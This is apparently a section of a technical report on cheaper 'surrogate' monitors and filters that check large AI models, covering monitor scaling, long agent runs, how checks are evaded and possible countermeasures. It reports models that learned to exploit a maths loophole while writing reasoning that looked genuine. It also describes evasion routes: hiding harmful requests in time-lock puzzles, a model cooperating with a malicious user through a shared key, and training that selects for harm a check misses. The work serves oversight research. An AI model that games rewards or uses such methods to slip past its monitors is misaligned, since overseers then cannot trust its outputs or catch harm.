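The results for Llama 2 fit this pattern. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71 for a model about as accurate as itself, 0.67 for a somewhat better one and 0.66 for GPT-4. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than accuracy.

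A larger monitor may help only up to a point. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths problems with a loophole, such as the correct answer disguised as the problem's number. The models learned to use the loophole while writing reasoning that looked genuine. Monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters judged whether the reasoning was real. Larger monitors did better in every case, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than the 14-billion-parameter one. The more capable cheating models were also harder to catch, because their reasoning was better written. Yet all the cheating models were much smaller than the largest monitor, whereas a surrogate is normally smaller than the model it checks.

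The researchers had more success with TRACE, a method that produces a single number. It cuts the written reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer, and measures how early the model can give the answer that earns the reward. A model that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning, while one that copies the answer needs almost none. In one maths test, TRACE had an F1 score close to 1.0, while the largest monitor levelled off at about 0.7. TRACE doesn't need a monitor that grows with the model, but it does need an automatic way to score each forced answer. Engineers have this for maths problems but seldom for open-ended writing.

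### Long runs by AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task, and many different sequences can be acceptable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, points out that a person can't approve every action of an agent meant to run unattended. Most of the checking therefore has to be automatic.

Gaps in coverage add up over a long run, as false alarms do. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) considers a monitor that covers 99% of the ways an agent can affect the world. The chance that at least one of n independent actions falls outside its coverage is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 actions and over 99% for 500. The paper concludes that such a monitor is inadequate for agents, which seems too strong because most uncovered actions are harmless. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, whether or not the monitor covers it, a run of 500 actions has about a 0.5% chance of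 including a harmful action that the monitor doesn't cover. Harm that takes several steps also gives the monitor several chances to catch it, although a monitor that misses one step may well miss similar ones.

Checking each action separately can also miss a run that drifts from its task through steps that each look reasonable. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) proposes using fixed rules to update a trust state as the agent works. The trust state is meant to track whether the whole run still matches the task the user delegated. Such rules are readable, but they depend on an accurate record of what the agent did.

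Giving a check more history doesn't necessarily make it better. Xu cites an experiment in which attackers spread a harmful change over many small updates to a program. Monitors that received more of the past updates remained easy to evade, but adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between updates cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%. *The Horizon Gap* reports that three different monitors beat three copies of one monitor by a factor of 2.4, with the same total compute.

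Monitors themselves can also fail in long sessions. When Xu placed the possible leak in the middle of an agent's session and gave the monitors a second run and a comparison rule, five of seven models did at least as well in sessions of 64 turns as in sessions of 2. The other two lost up to 39 percentage points and scored barely above chance. Their scores on short sessions did not predict this, so an operator has to test a language-model monitor on runs as long as those it will check.

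## How can a surrogate check be evaded?

An output evades a surrogate check when it is wrong or harmful but raises no alarm. This often happens by accident, because the surrogate is wrong with high confidence on that input. A user may also have shaped the input to avoid an alarm. Training can also produce evasion if engineers reward the large model for outputs that the check doesn't flag. These cases need different countermeasures.

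### Errors that nobody intended

A surrogate can be wrong with high confidence because its inputs leave out the fact that decides the case, because its training labels contained the same mistake the large model makes, or because a new input only looks familiar. In each case its score is low, so moving the threshold a little won't help.

Accidental evasion doesn't change in response to the check, so a check that misses 20% of errors this month will miss about 20% next month if the models and inputs stay the same. Engineers can estimate the rate by labelling a random sample of the outputs that raised no alarm. The misses may still be concentrated in one group, since a surrogate that is wrong about an unusual kind of patient will probably be wrong every time.

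### Users who shape their inputs

The catch rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't apply to a user who chooses inputs to get past the check. Even a low miss rate adds up over repeated attempts, as it does over an agent's long run. If a check catches 99% of harmful requests, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Real attempts aren't independent. A check that always gives the same text the same score will block every exact repeat of a request it has blocked. But a user who learns something from each refusal may succeed much more often than this calculation implies.

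A surrogate check can be evaded because a classifier relies on features that accompanied harm in its training data, and harm can occur without them. The large model can usually interpret more kinds of input than the surrogate can, and any input that only the large model can interpret may evade the check. Tests in which nobody adapts to the check, such as RED's test on artificial adversarial samples, provide little evidence about this weakness.

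### Training against the check

Training can teach a large model to evade a check even if the model doesn't know about it or intend anything, because training makes rewarded outputs more common, whatever the reason for the reward. In Wang, Joshi and colleagues' maths experiment, for example, the models learned to exploit a loophole while writing reasoning that looked genuine.

Suppose a large model produces 100 harmful outputs per 1,000, and the check flags 80 of them and no acceptable ones. The engineers penalise flagged outputs in training. The harmful outputs also take a shortcut that earns extra reward when the check misses it. Relative to acceptable outputs, each round of training cuts flagged harmful outputs to a quarter and doubles unflagged ones. The numbers per 1,000 outputs are then:

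| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, not flagged | All harmful | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| After round 1 | 21 | 42 | 63 | 33% |
| After round 2 | 5 | 81 | 86 | 6% |
| After round 3 | 1 | 151 | 152 | 1% |

Harmful outputs have increased by half, while alarms have fallen from 80 to 1, which could be mistaken for success. The surrogate is unchanged, but training has selected for the kind of harm it can't detect.

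The result is milder if the shortcut earns no extra reward. Harmful outputs then fall to 23 per 1,000 after three rounds, although the check catches only 6% of them. But if the check was already blocking flagged outputs, training makes users no safer. About 2.2% of the outputs that reach them are harmful, the same rate as before training, and the only improvement is that the system refuses less often. Real training could do better, because a model that learns to avoid flagged harm may also produce less of the similar harm that the check misses.

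Training a model against its check does less damage when the check's signal closely matches what the engineers want. Phan and colleagues penalised their pendulum network for actions that the check rejected, and it stopped proposing them. In their simulator, every action that passed the check was recoverable, so training could not favour failures that the check missed. A classifier that estimates harm from examples leaves much more room for undetected failures.

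Engineers can also select for evasion without penalizing alarms in training. If they compare 20 versions of a large model and release the one with the fewest alarms, they may be choosing the version with the fewest errors or the one whose errors the surrogate is worst at catching.

### A theorem about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some large models, no filter with less computing power than the model and no access to its internals can make the model safe. The main theorem concerns prompt filters, which accept or reject a request before the large model processes it. Engineers may query the large model while training the filter, but in use the filter receives only the prompt.

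The assumption that the filter is weaker than the large model is realistic, and surrogate checks usually satisfy it. Ball and colleagues point out that anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the large model could use the filter instead. They also require the filter to accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. Finally, they assume that innocent prompts are highly varied.

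The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996. Its maker can create it quickly, but anyone else needs a long computation to solve it, and extra processors don't help. The standard version asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Each step needs the result of the one before.

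For example, let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Squaring r ten times modulo n gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can get this answer faster by replacing the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t is large enough that the squarings take as long as the maker wants.

A time-lock puzzle can hide a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. The large model has time to solve the puzzle and then carries out the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it. Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, no such filter can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

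They also prove versions in which the large model cooperates with the malicious user through a secret or public key. These versions hold against any filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual definition of "efficient"), including filters more powerful than the large model. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

### Output filters

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it receives the large model's answer along with the prompt. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is about harm that is hard to recognise, and their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

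For any large model, there is provably another model, about as fast, and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the large model. The proof uses a definition of harm chosen for this purpose, under which whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that no efficient filter has time to solve. The result shows that no efficient filter can always determine an output's consequences by examining it, but it doesn't imply that a classifier will fail to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent.

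### Why the theorems don't predict failure rates

The main theorem shows that a model exists for which every weaker prompt filter fails. That model contains a routine for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem doesn't show that the models people use are like it. A filter could catch 99% or 10% of the harmful prompts sent to a real model without contradicting the theorem, so only tests on that model can show how well the filter works.

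Ball and colleagues argue that even contrived weaknesses deserve attention. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack. But their conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved" with external filters goes further than their proof, which rules out a guarantee for all models but leaves open whether a filter can adequately protect a particular one.

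The main theorem's argument against external filters also doesn't apply directly to probes, because a probe reads the large model's activations, but this doesn't prove that probes work.

### Do the cryptographic results of autumn 2026 matter?

The standard time-lock puzzle is secure only if factoring n is hard and no other method speeds up the squaring. Nobody has proved either. The second condition belongs to a separate branch of theory. Guan and Montgomery's *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography* formally separates functions that resist parallel computing from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so confidence in one kind doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

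In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The puzzle doesn't depend on that hypothesis, and factoring methods that take less than exponential time have existed for decades. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm also doesn't extend to hard problems in general. A practical proof that P = NP would be much more serious because it would make factoring easy, but that question was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

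The news is less clear about RSA encryption, which also relies on the difficulty of factoring. AI agents at Google DeepMind made 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper to attack, but Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, so a puzzle's maker can use a number of that size. Then, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned of undisclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves and that RSA might be safe for now. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, says RSA is unaffected. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive telling people to assume RSA is affected. Otto (2026),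 in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials did not say anyone had broken current encryption.

Ball and colleagues also mention newer puzzles based on a version of learning with errors (LWE), a lattice problem. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured forms of this problem. The unstructured form apparently remains unbroken (Aaronson, 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*). A panel of cryptographers found no new attack by conventional computers and estimated that the quantum attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

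As of early December 2026, no published result breaks the assumption, although the undisclosed discoveries leave some doubt about the RSA version, which a large quantum computer would break. One of the theorems would hold even if the assumption were broken, because a model and a user who share a secret in advance can hide a single request without any cryptographic assumption. If time-lock puzzles turned out to be impossible, the main theorem's proof would fail, but real filters would be no better than before.

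### Comparing the countermeasures

| Countermeasure | Evasion it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the check the full context | Accidental errors, shaped inputs | More computation per output |
| Combining different kinds of check | Accidental errors, shaped inputs | More false alarms |
| Escalation | Accidental errors and shaped inputs that look at least slightly suspicious | Reviewers' time or a larger model |
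| Keeping the check's signal out of training | Training against the check | A useful training signal |
| Retesting against people who adapt | Shaped inputs | Skilled testers, again after every change |

**Full context.** A check that processes the request together with the answer has fewer blind spots. It also avoids the evasion in the main theorem's proof, where the model answers the hidden request openly and a check on the answer could recognise it. The overhead can be considerable, as it was for Anthropic's exchange classifier. Longer inputs can also make a monitor less reliable, as happened with some of Xu's monitors in long sessions.

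**Different kinds of check.** Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and an output is flagged if either raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second check misses half of what the first one misses, together they miss 5%. With a false-alarm rate of 1% each, the combined rate can reach 2%. A user has to get past both checks with the same input, which is harder if one is a classifier and the other looks up facts or runs code. Combining checks does little to prevent evasion learned in training if both signals are part of the reward, because training then favours outputs that both miss.

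A second stage helps only with cases the surrogate escalates to it. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the first stage cannot distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones, so it would escalate both at the same rate.

Engineers can partly close this gap by escalating a random 1% of the outputs that raised no alarm. A single harmful output would probably still get through, but if a user obtained 100, at least one would probably be reviewed. When harmful outputs are rare, however, almost all the outputs reviewed this way will be acceptable.

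Keeping the check's signal out of training preserves its catch rate, at least against changes that training would otherwise cause. In the example above, the large model would still produce 100 harmful outputs per 1,000, and the check would still catch 80. Engineers would have to reduce those 100 in a less easy way, such as correcting the training data. They would also have to avoid choosing between versions of the model by counting alarms, which is tempting when they see that count every day. As a compromise, they can train with one check and reserve a different kind for measurement, but the reserved check can still lose value if it shares the first one's blind spots.

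Measuring how well a check resists evasion requires people who try to evade it. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate of similar attempts could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). Later attackers may also be more skilled, as when outside experts beat a cascade that had withstood Anthropic's bounty programme. A result applies only to the versions tested, so changing either the large model or the check requires a new test. Repairs can also add false alarms, as Anthropic's did for Fable 5.

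### Simplicity helps both sides

An engineer can work through every case of the braking rule and prove which commands it will allow. A controller or person who knows the rule can also work out which commands will pass. This hardly matters for the braking rule, because any command that passes still leaves the car able to stop, as long as the rule's assumptions hold.

Knowing how a check works matters much more when the check relies on indirect signs of harm, because someone who knows which signs a small classifier uses also knows which harmful outputs it will miss. A simple boundary also takes fewer observations to learn than a complicated one, so both a persistent user and a training process can find its gaps sooner. Keeping the check secret slows the user down, but it also prevents outsiders from verifying the check, and it has no effect on a training process that receives the check's scores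 as reward.

A more complex surrogate is harder for an attacker to model, and larger classifiers were consistently more robust in Sharma and colleagues' tests. But the surrogate's own engineers can't find its gaps by inspection either. A small surrogate is quick to retrain, so if engineers discover that someone has learned its boundary, they can replace it sooner, provided they have examples of what it missed.
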